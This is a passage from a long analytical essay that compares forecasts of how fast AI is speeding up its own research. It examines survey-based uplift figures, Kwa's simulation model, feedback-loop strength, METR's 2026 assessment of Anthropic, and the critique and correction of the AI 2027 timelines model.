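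Anthropic's other two surveys do not show steady growth either. The median was 2x in November 2025 and, according to The Memo, 2x again in February 2026. Uplift minus one therefore quadrupled in two months, stayed flat for three and tripled in the next two. A forecaster who started from the Opus 4.5 survey instead of the Sonnet 4.5 one would get a doubling time of 3.2 months, even before correcting for Mythos Preview.

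### Other curves through the same points

For the same survey figures, the time needed to get from 4x to 20x depends on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1.25x and 4x rises by about 0.39 a month and takes another 41 months to reach 20x. If uplift itself grows exponentially, it takes about 10 months, and if uplift minus one grows exponentially, it takes about 5.

The table repeats this calculation for the medians in METR's survey, 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. The survey measures the value of work rather than coding speed, so 20x on that scale would not necessarily mean an Automated Coder. The medians still show how much the curve's shape matters when the data are further from the target.

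| Shape | Months from 4x to 20x (Anthropic) | Months from 2x to 20x (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 41 | 309 |
| Exponential growth in uplift | 10 | 64 |
| Exponential growth in uplift minus one | 5 | 29 |
| Superexponential, *a*/(*T* − *t*) | 2.5 | 20 |
| Any curve with a ceiling below 20x | never | never |

With METR's figures, all the curves that give a finite wait pass exactly through both points, yet their waits range from under two years to almost 26. No change to a single input in Kokotajlo's formula had nearly as large an effect.

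A ceiling just above 20x can also cause a long delay. If uplift minus one follows a logistic curve through Anthropic's two points, going from 4x to 20x takes 7.6 months with a ceiling of 30x and 12.4 months with a ceiling of 21x.

Extending the curves into the past gives some reason to prefer fitting an exponential to uplift minus one. For March 2025, six months before the Sonnet 4.5 survey, a straight line through Anthropic's points gives an uplift below zero, which is impossible. Exponential growth in uplift gives 0.46x, meaning AI more than halved people's output. Exponential growth in uplift minus one gives 1.03x, which is at least plausible. This is evidence only about the start of the curve, and growth could still change shape between 4x and 20x.

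The five-month wait, counted from April 2026, would have ended in September 2026. In mid-August, the AI Futures Project's simulation, run with Kokotajlo's inputs, still gave a median date more than a year away. He evidently does not accept the survey figures and their growth rate as they stand.

Respondents to METR's survey expected much slower growth. They forecast 2.5x for March 2027, while extrapolating from their two earlier answers gives 2.7x if uplift grows linearly, 3.1x if it grows exponentially, and 4.3x if uplift minus one grows exponentially. Their forecast implies that uplift minus one will take about 20 months to double, compared with 7 months over the previous year. They may have underestimated exponential growth, as people often do, or they may have seen limits in their own work that a fitted curve would not reflect. An answer near 4.3x in a repeat survey would be strong evidence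 against their forecast, though it might have the same biases as the earlier answers.

### Whether survey bias cancels out

Kokotajlo accepts that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. He argues that the surveys can still show how fast the uplift is growing, unless the bias has increased significantly over time. Whether his argument holds depends on what people exaggerate.

Suppose staff always report twice the gain they actually get from AI, so they report a 12.5% gain as 25% and a 150% gain as 300%. True uplift then rose from 1.125x to 2.5x. Uplift minus one still grew twelvefold, so the doubling time is still two months and Kokotajlo is right in this case.

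If staff overstated their total output with AI by 20%, whatever its level, the reported 1.25x and 4x correspond to a true 1.04x and 3.33x. Uplift minus one then grew 56-fold, with a doubling time of only 1.2 months. A constant percentage bias makes uplift minus one appear to grow more slowly than it did. If staff overstated their output by 25%, true uplift in September 2025 was exactly 1x, so uplift minus one was zero and had no doubling time.

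People have made errors larger than that. The developers in METR's first trial believed their uplift was 1.25x, the same as the median in the Sonnet 4.5 survey, but the measured figure was 0.84x. Anthropic's researchers may have judged better. But if they were equally mistaken, uplift minus one was negative in September 2025, and repeated doubling would never make it positive.

The bias toward exaggeration may also have grown, even if nobody's attitude to AI changed, because Anthropic went from asking seven researchers who had tested the model for over two hours to polling 130 employees on Slack. If the 1.25x was accurate, but true uplift with Mythos Preview was Greenblatt's 1.75x for research engineering rather than 4x, then uplift minus one only tripled. That gives a doubling time of 4.4 months, or 7.9 months with the correction for Mythos Preview's early arrival.

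Kokotajlo's inputs also imply that staff overstated their gains more over time. If the speed-up is 2x in August 2026 and the gain over 1x doubles every five months, the speed-up was 1.22x in September 2025, almost the same as in the survey, and about 1.6x in April 2026, when staff reported 4x. Mythos Preview's early arrival explains part of this gap. Even after correcting for that, a five-month doubling time fits both surveys only if staff exaggerated their gain about twice as much in the Mythos Preview poll as in the Sonnet 4.5 survey.

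## Letting the speed-up feed back on progress: simulation models

Kokotajlo's formula keeps the doubling time at five months until the Automated Coder arrives. But if AI speeds up research, better models should arrive sooner, and each doubling should take less time than the one before. On the other hand, improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. A simulation model tracks both effects by recalculating the pace of progress at every step from the AI available at the time.

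For a rough estimate of how much the feedback could matter, suppose coding uplift applied to all research and Greenblatt's formula converted it into the pace of AI progress. At Kokotajlo's starting uplift of 2x, progress would be about 1.3 times as fast as without AI, and at 20x it would be 3.8 times as fast. If each doubling of (uplift minus one) requires the same amount of progress, the first doubling takes 4.6 months and the fourth takes 2.2. The Automated Coder then arrives after 14 months instead of 21, in October 2027 instead of May 2028. That matches the median of the AI Futures Project's full simulation, but partly by luck, because improvements also get harder to find in the simulation, which this calculation leaves out.

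### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In his February 2026 note for METR, Kwa built a simpler version with eight, which took him about 15 hours. Its main equation describes how fast software efficiency, *S*, improves:

*S*′ = *R* · *S*^(1 − *β*), where *R* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* · *C*^*ζ*

*S*′ is the rate at which *S* rises, *R* is research output, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the automated share of the work. Dividing *L* by 1 − *f* applies Amdahl's law, since people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do. The exponents *α* and *ζ* set how much extra labour and computing power add to research output. The exponent *β* sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. For *S* to keep growing by the same percentage each year, research output must rise by a factor of 2^*β* every time *S* doubles.

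The automated share follows Kwa's logistic curve in effective compute (*C* times *S*). Better software therefore raises the automated share, which raises research output, which improves the software further.

| Quantity | Kwa's assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Automated share *f* in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/*v*, the slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
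| *β*, how quickly improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |
| *α* + *ζ*, returns to labour and compute together | 0.8 to 1 |
| *α*/(*α* + *ζ*), labour's part of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Research staff | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

Kwa ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032, although the note gives the date as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. Under Amdahl's law, 99% automation means a parallel uplift of 100x. In most runs, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035.

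A short calculation gives nearly the same date. A logistic curve becomes a straight line when *f* is converted to ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which is measured in logits. The middle of Kwa's range for January 2026, 37.5%, is −0.5 logits, and 99% is 4.6 logits, so *f* has to rise by 5.1 logits. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first. With 1/*v* at 2.85, the middle of its range, that adds ln 13 ÷ 2.85, or 0.9 logits a year. At that rate, *f* reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031.

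Solving the full equations with the middle value of every range gives early 2033. Even with the feedback, this is no earlier than the straight-line date, because growth in staff and computing power slows from 2029, and by mid-2032 software efficiency is improving 2.7-fold a year instead of fivefold.

The feedback is weak. If AI's help with research stayed at its January 2026 level and nothing else in the equations changed, 99% automation would arrive in late 2033, only about nine months later than with the feedback. By early 2033, computing power has grown about 280-fold, which multiplies research output by 49, and staff growth multiplies it by 1.7. Automation shrinks the human share of the work from 62.5% to 1%, but this multiplies research output by only 2.4 because *α* is about 0.2.

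This explains why the date hardly depends on labour's part of the returns. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, *β* and 1/*v* matter most, but a *β* of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation pushes it past 2036 only when 1/*v* exceeds 3.6; at that value, effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Kwa suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

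One commenter on the note tested how much of this came from the research equation. They expected bottlenecks between labour and compute to be crucial, as many economists do, and replaced Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula with a CES formula that allows for them. That delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. They then set *β* so high that software stopped improving altogether, and the model still reached 99% by 2045 from compute growth alone. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth in compute seemed to determine most of the result.

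Kwa agreed that the curve was very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it. Another commenter found the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 implausibly high, and Kwa replied that his overall views were more uncertain than the model's output. His simulations vary eight numbers within their ranges but always use a logistic curve, so if the last tasks are much harder than the curve implies, none of the simulations will include the resulting delay.

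### What uplift does in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model also uses a logistic curve for coding automation. It fixes the curve's position with two points, the group's estimate of present coding uplift and the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, where the curve passes 100%.

In the December 2025 version, the second point came from time horizon. The group simulated the growth of effective compute without AI assistance so that it could restate METR's trend as time horizon against effective compute rather than date. It then extended the trend to the time horizon it thought an Automated Coder would need (a median of about 125 years). Present uplift therefore affected how much AI sped up research along the way, but not how capable AI had to become.

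This is why one time-horizon setting could, as Kwa objected, move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier or harder than the last. Suppose AI needs 16 more doublings and the first takes four months. If they all take four months, the wait is a little over five years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, the wait is under three years, and if each takes 10% more, it is 12 years. METR's data cannot distinguish between these cases when most of the doublings are still to come.

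In a discussion with readers, Kwa argued that uplift is already evidence against dates as late as 2049. He used the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.6x for parallel uplift at the start of 2026, which corresponds to 37.5% automation. If the share a year earlier was at most 20%, automation was rising by at least 0.88 logits a year. At that rate, AI would automate 95% of AI research by the time its horizon reached 14 years, long before it reached 125 years.

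But the 1.6x was out of date, and the group's real figure was 1.8x, which implies 44% automation and a slope of 1.16 logits a year. Extending the slope from the 1.6x figure to 99% automation gives late 2031, while the slope from 1.8x gives early 2030. A difference of 0.2x in one estimate of present uplift moves the date by about 20 months. One respondent to Kwa doubted that uplift could narrow the forecast much, because there was so little evidence about its level or trend.

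After the Automated Coder milestone, the AI Futures Model adds a kind of feedback that Kwa's model lacks. It treats research taste as a separate skill that makes each experiment more valuable as it improves. If taste improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, progress accelerates even without more compute. In December 2025, the group's simulations ranged from superintelligence within months of fully automated research to an acceleration that faded until companies acquired more compute. There is some evidence that AI's taste is improving. Anthropic figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues show that Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. However, choosing well among given options is only part of taste, and a person still has to notice which question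 is worth asking.

### Bottlenecks in the wider economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) also models growth that depends on both automated and unautomated tasks, but over a much longer period. In its model of the American economy, every task is a "weak link", meaning that output depends on all of them and an abundance of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Automation helps by moving tasks from people, whose productivity rises slowly, to machines, whose productivity has risen at least five percentage points a year faster. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American business would have lost essentially all of its productivity growth up to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950.

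In the model, automation then speeds up the search for new ideas, including ideas for more automation. Growth accelerates for at least the next 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than with constant growth, and 19% higher by 2060. One version of the model eventually leads to infinite income. Another leaves a few tasks to people forever, which brings growth back down to the pace of human improvement. The two versions look almost the same for 75 years. A forecaster with early data on AI research has similar trouble telling one possible ceiling on the speed-up from another.

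Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers are very preliminary, mainly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry was automated. A larger obstacle to applying their result to AI research is that their machines improve a few percentage points a year faster than people, while effective compute in Kwa's model grows 13-fold a year. Kwa thinks the disagreement depends on whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model is therefore a poor guide to when AI research will speed up, but their explanation for the slowness still applies to any part of research that AI cannot take over.

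Most of these models also take computing power as given, although better AI brings in money to buy more of it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes that loop. Investment increases effective compute, which automates more tasks, and automation raises economic output, some of which pays for further investment. The model allows for the cost of expanding production quickly and for limits on energy. But it covers the whole economy instead of one company, assumes a fixed list of tasks, and leaves out the availability of data. It also assumes that investors choose what is best for society as a whole, which real companies have no reason to do.

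The investment loop is another reason an uplift curve could steepen. A company whose models sell well can buy more chips for experiments, even if its researchers haven't become faster. Weak sales could have the opposite effect, since Kwa's date depends heavily on computing power that somebody has to finance.

### How strong the loop is

Whether AI can keep accelerating its own development depends on the strength of the loop, which is different from the size of the speed-up. A single improvement could double the pace of research without setting off another. Cunningham and colleagues speak of "self-sustaining acceleration" when progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

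return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research compares growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research effort. As *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) explains, the return is 1 if doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is how many points a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they set it at 6.5.

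With those values, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. To check whether this is happening, the paper compares Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when uplift was near 1x. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about a 4x uplift, the gain would be only about 9% per point.

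The loop would then have a strength of 0.56, where 1 is self-sustaining. But each input is uncertain enough to change the answer. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research inputs still tripling, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%. Using Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55x would weaken the loop. The table combines these cases and adds a figure for Kwa's model, which is explained below.

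| Assumptions | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| 4x uplift, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.56 |
| 4x uplift, algorithms improve 10x a year | 1.18 |
| 1.55x uplift, algorithms improve 3x a year | 0.18 |
| 1.55x uplift, algorithms improve 10x a year | 0.37 |
| Kwa's model, middle values | 0.11 |

In Kwa's model, once AI does nearly all of the work, a 1% gain in software efficiency removes *v* percent of the remaining human share. This raises research output by *αv* percent, while further improvements become *β* percent harder. The strength of the feedback loop is therefore *αv*/*β*. Even the most favourable values in his ranges give 0.78, so software progress in his model can never accelerate by itself. The model can still reach near-complete automation in 2032, as he forecasts, because computing power keeps growing independently of the loop.

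Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, judges the loop similarly but draws a more sceptical conclusion. His *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, that is 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale above, close to the result for Greenblatt's uplift with the slower estimate of algorithmic progress. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, in September 2026 he pointed to OpenAI data in which AI could automate only short stretches of research, to diminishing returns, and to the absence of any visible acceleration. He also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

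An average over 16 points may hide a feedback loop that has recently become stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic's newer staff polls appear to fit this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If true research effort had also doubled, the increase would meet the 15% threshold only if the two models were less than about five points apart. The gap would have to be smaller still because staff probably overstate their gains and coding is only part of research.

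OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows the company finds the agents useful, but also that research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithms do not improve correspondingly faster, the return to research is below 1. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

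The loop could also be strong for a while and then weaken. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each taking half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process may look explosive, but even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and a curve fitted during one would miss the slowdown that follows. Some improvements also work only in large training runs, so a company might discover better algorithms faster than it acquires the computing power to benefit from them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that such friction will keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential, with more repetition and waste as companies add agents.

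### Whether progress has sped up

If feedback already matters, capability should be rising faster than before. Epoch's index does show a faster trend starting in early 2024, but Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, points out that this was at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suspects companies have been scaling up new and expensive training methods from a small base, which would produce a temporary burst. Todd's spring 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

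Anthropic's estimates rose over the year. In April it said that AI had not come close to doubling its pace. By late September, as Zvi recounts, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put progress at at least 1.5 times its earlier rate, and a later card for a smaller model put it at about 1.7 times. These figures include speed-up from any cause, so they do not by themselves show that AI caused a sustained increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

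The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team reviewed internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

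This result depends heavily on whether unreleased models are included. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. A jump of five and a half months, the lead implied by the AI Futures Project's correction, would make a year of progress look about 1.5 times as fast. A single jump no longer explains the scores once the newer internal models are included.

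The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other companies' models reduces the figure to 1.4x. The next table applies METR's guess that AI causes 80% of the current acceleration to each of these figures, then uses Greenblatt's formula to calculate the researcher uplift that would account for AI's share.

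| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Pace with only AI's part of the acceleration | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest analysis) | 1.08x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x (other companies included) | 1.32x | 2.0x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.72x | 3.8x |
| 2.9x (highest analysis) | 2.52x | 8.7x |

METR made its 80% guess for its own central estimate, so the other rows are only illustrations. Researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so uplift compared with no AI at all would be a little higher. The main estimate implies an uplift well above Greenblatt's 1.7x from August and Kwa's 2.5x, but far below the 12x that staff reported. Under the formula, a 12x uplift would make progress almost three times as fast.

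The evidence is hard to extrapolate for two reasons. First, the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which AI learns most easily. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will accelerate on such narrow abilities first, while research vision and other skills that are harder to check improve more slowly. If so, scores could keep accelerating without the Automated Coder or an automated researcher getting closer at the same rate. Second, Lorica notes that factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so AI's contribution has had less than a year to show a trend.

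METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the following year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that revealing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. Outside forecasters therefore have an estimate of how much faster Anthropic is moving, but little of the evidence they need to set *α*, *β* or *v* for the years ahead.

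## Checking a curve against events: the AI 2027 timelines model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up until AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes the model behind the scenario's early dates, including a curve for how much AI would speed up research. Critics soon examined the model line by line, and it can now be compared with 18 months of events.

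The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, which is a harder target than the Automated Coder. A company reaches this target when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

### How the model interpolated research speed

The simpler of the model's two versions begins with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks with 80% success. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need this time horizon to reach ten working years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Both assumed that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would keep doubling at that rate, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and 10% that each would take 10% more. The model then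 adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.

The result is the amount of progress needed, measured in months at the 2024 pace. AI assistance reduces the calendar time this progress takes. The model estimates the reduction by interpolating between a present research speed and the speed at the superhuman-coder milestone.

Both values are judgements. Jurkovic guessed that AI was making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, which gives a central value of about 1.1x. Lifland chose 8.5x for the milestone, and Jurkovic chose 5.5x. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why such figures are far below the speed-up in coding. They expected superhuman coders to write code about 100 times as fast, but people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and choose what to try next. They estimated a 5x speed-up for software research as a whole.

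Write *m* for the present research speed, *M* for the speed at the milestone, and *q* for the fraction of the distance already covered. The published code calculated research speed *V* as:

*V* = *m* · (*M*/*m*)^*q*

Lifland had intended a different formula:

*V* = 1 + (*m* − 1) · [(*M* − 1)/(*m* − 1)]^*q*

The published code makes the whole speed-up grow exponentially, but Lifland intended only the part above 1x to do so, as in the August 2026 method. With *m* at 1.1 and *M* at 8.5, the code gives a research speed of 3.06x at the halfway point, compared with 1.87x under the intended formula.

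In the model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power. AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so overall progress runs at (*V* + 1)/2 times the 2024 pace. The table shows the resulting timeline with Lifland's median inputs, leaving out smaller adjustments such as an expected slowdown in investment from 2029.

| Research speed | Months if doublings take equal time | Months if each takes 10% less |
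|---|---|---|
| No further help from AI | 77 | 41 |
| Intended formula | 50 | 27 |
| Published code | 40 | 21 |

Even the intended formula shortens the wait by about a third, and the coding error shortens it by another five to ten months. Lifland and Jurkovic later estimated that the error had made their median date about nine months too early.

### A horizon that becomes infinite in 45 months

The other source of acceleration is the rule that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time. This happens even if AI gives researchers no extra help. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is:

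*t* = 4.5 · (1 − 0.9^*n*)/0.1

As *n* grows, this approaches 45 months, so the curve doubles infinitely many times in less than four years. The date it becomes infinite does not depend on the starting horizon.

A reader tested this by running the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the change delayed the date in runs with steady or lengthening doubling times.

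Under the 10% rule, going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only eight months, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With a constant doubling time, those 36 doublings would add more than 13 years.

Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. He argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. Under his correction, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would need about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. The correction makes the model more consistent but doesn't change the forecast for an AI that starts at 15 minutes.

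### Objections to the shape

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. He thought Lifland and Jurkovic had given little reason for choosing this curve, although it largely determined the early dates.

One of their arguments was that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. Titotal replied that this could be a temporary burst or the start of a faster but steady trend. He also fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the horizon was infinite on one curve and only a few months long on the other.

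Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that people find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Under their 10% rule, the later step takes about 37% less time than the earlier one. Titotal doubted that this would carry over to language models, which learn from examples and have seen far more short tasks than long ones.

Another argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. But if older models had waited longer before release, the true gap between old and new models was wider than their release dates suggested, which would make recent progress look faster than it was. Lifland and Jurkovic now describe their argument as mistaken.

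Titotal also objected that the 10% had no uncertainty attached. The next table shows how much that figure matters, without counting any help from AI in research.

| Time saved on each doubling | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months until the horizon is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | never |
| 5% | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 28 | 30 |
| 20% | 22 | 22.5 |

When Lifland added uncertainty to this number, the median date moved by only about a month. Values above and below 10% probably offset each other, so the change would have affected the range of dates more than the median.

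Lifland accepted that his original reasoning about the choice of curve was underdeveloped. After thinking about it further, he concluded that he should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45% probability. He relied partly on the infinite-horizon argument that Kokotajlo also makes. He also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one task to another better than specialized knowledge does.

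But his own intuitions didn't closely match the 10% rule. Based on coding projects he had worked on, he expected the doublings to become much easier only once tasks took weeks or months. If so, measurements of horizons in minutes or hours could neither confirm nor rule out the bend. He found no better function that was equally simple, and the December 2025 model kept this one with a median reduction of 8% per doubling.

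The model's other version had a similar problem with a logistic curve. It started from scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which the best model scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of around 2.0 and estimated when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human. When titotal instead estimated the ceiling from the data, he got a value close to the scores AI had already achieved. He did not believe that result, but it showed that the ceiling could not be reliably estimated from the data.

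He also found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates for reaching 1.5, and Jurkovic's were mostly earlier than those the curve implied. Lifland defended adjusting the result by judgement but agreed that this part of the model served little purpose, and the group later dropped it.

### Running the speed-up backwards

A curve that describes how AI speeds up research should give sensible values for the past. Titotal ran the published code backwards with Jurkovic's inputs and found a research speed of about 0.6x in 2022. Taken literally, that figure means AI tools slowed research by 40% that year. But Jurkovic guessed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress slightly faster.

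This revealed the coding error. As with Anthropic's survey figures, a curve in which the speed-up itself grows exponentially falls below 1x when extended back in time, while the intended formula never does. Lifland's group paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for pointing out mistakes.

The group then compared the intended formula with estimates of past speed-ups. Six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated how much earlier models had sped up research, counting GPT-2 as 1x. Their combined estimate was 1.0008x for GPT-3 and 1.09x for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The group considered the differences between the intended curve and these estimates to be within its uncertainty. But the estimates are recollections from people connected with the forecast, so the agreement shows that the formula fits the group's beliefs about past speed-ups, which is weaker than showing that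 it fits the actual speed-ups.

The same error had distorted the test of the horizon curve. The faster-than-exponential version fitted METR's earlier measurements badly with the published code but much better with the intended formula. Lifland attributed much of the better fit to luck, since nobody had checked it before publication.

A public graph added to the confusion. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who wrote the scenario's text, presented new METR results as consistent with a rising curve on the *AI 2027* website. Titotal found that neither version of the model had produced that curve. Its caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, while the model used 10%. The group later found that a separate bug had made the curve rise too fast in 2025. It argued that a typical run of the actual model would have matched the new results better, so the wrong graph had understated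 its case.

### What the revisions changed

Lifland had already begun revising the model in May 2025, partly in response to Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic report that, of the changes to the simpler version, a better treatment of diminishing returns had the largest effect, moving the median 13 months later. The original had assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would also permanently improve twice as fast.

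Together, the May changes moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to February 2029. Correcting the interpolation moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

With median inputs and faster-than-exponential horizon growth, the original model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. The group divided this five-year delay roughly as follows.

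| Reason for the change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Computing power for experiments included as an input | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Updated estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons at 80% success growing more slowly than expected. Nearly all of the rest came from changes to the model's structure or to judgements about its inputs.

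The two years in the first row come from both diminishing returns and lower research speeds on the way to the milestone. About half of the reduction in those speeds comes from fixing the interpolation error, and the other half from a new method that gives even lower values than Lifland originally intended.

Lifland's personal forecast changed less than the model's. In April 2025 he put his overall median at 2030, later than either version of the model did, because he expected factors outside the model to cause delays. In December he thought this adjustment had been right. Titotal also objected more broadly that people should not base life decisions on a model with so little support. The group answered that forecasters who reject such models still have to rely on intuition, and that it had never asked anyone to trust this one completely.

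### The forecast and the events

No company has announced a superhuman coder, so events so far can test only the model's predicted path towards one. The next table gives the research speed that each formula implies for August 2026, using Lifland's median inputs and a start date of April 2025.

| Formula | Doublings take equal time | Each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | 1.8x | 3.6x |
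| Intended formula | 1.3x | 1.7x |

Estimates from mid-2026 are closer to the intended formula than to the published code. Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7x researcher uplift corresponds to a research speed of about 1.3x under his formula, with computing power unchanged. Kwa's estimate of 2.5x uplift corresponds to a speed of about 1.7x. If the exponent on labour is 0.7 instead of 0.55, Kwa's speed rises to 1.9x, which could also be consistent with the published code if doublings take equal time. The code's 3.6x is too high for either estimate.

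METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic supports a higher value. Its main result implies a researcher uplift of about 3.8x, or a research speed of 2.1x. For that month, under the 10% rule, the intended formula gives 1.9x and the published code gives 4.6x. The intended formula agrees fairly well with METR's figure, the highest of these estimates, but the published code's result is still more than twice that figure.

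The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates range from 1.3x to 2.1x and many curves would fit them. A simpler calculation, which uses neither a time horizon nor an assumed speed at the superhuman-coder milestone, fits about as well. If the part of the speed-up above 1x grew exponentially between the group's recalled values for GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it doubled about every eight months. Extending that trend to August 2026 gives 1.4x.

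When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions, it found that uplift was well below what the scenario had predicted. Part of the gap arose because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting uplift. The original model applied its 1.1x on top of the 2024 pace, but AI was already helping in 2024, by a factor the group later estimated at 1.03x to 1.08x. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 1.09x compared with no AI, its gain over the 2024 pace was only about 1% to 6%.

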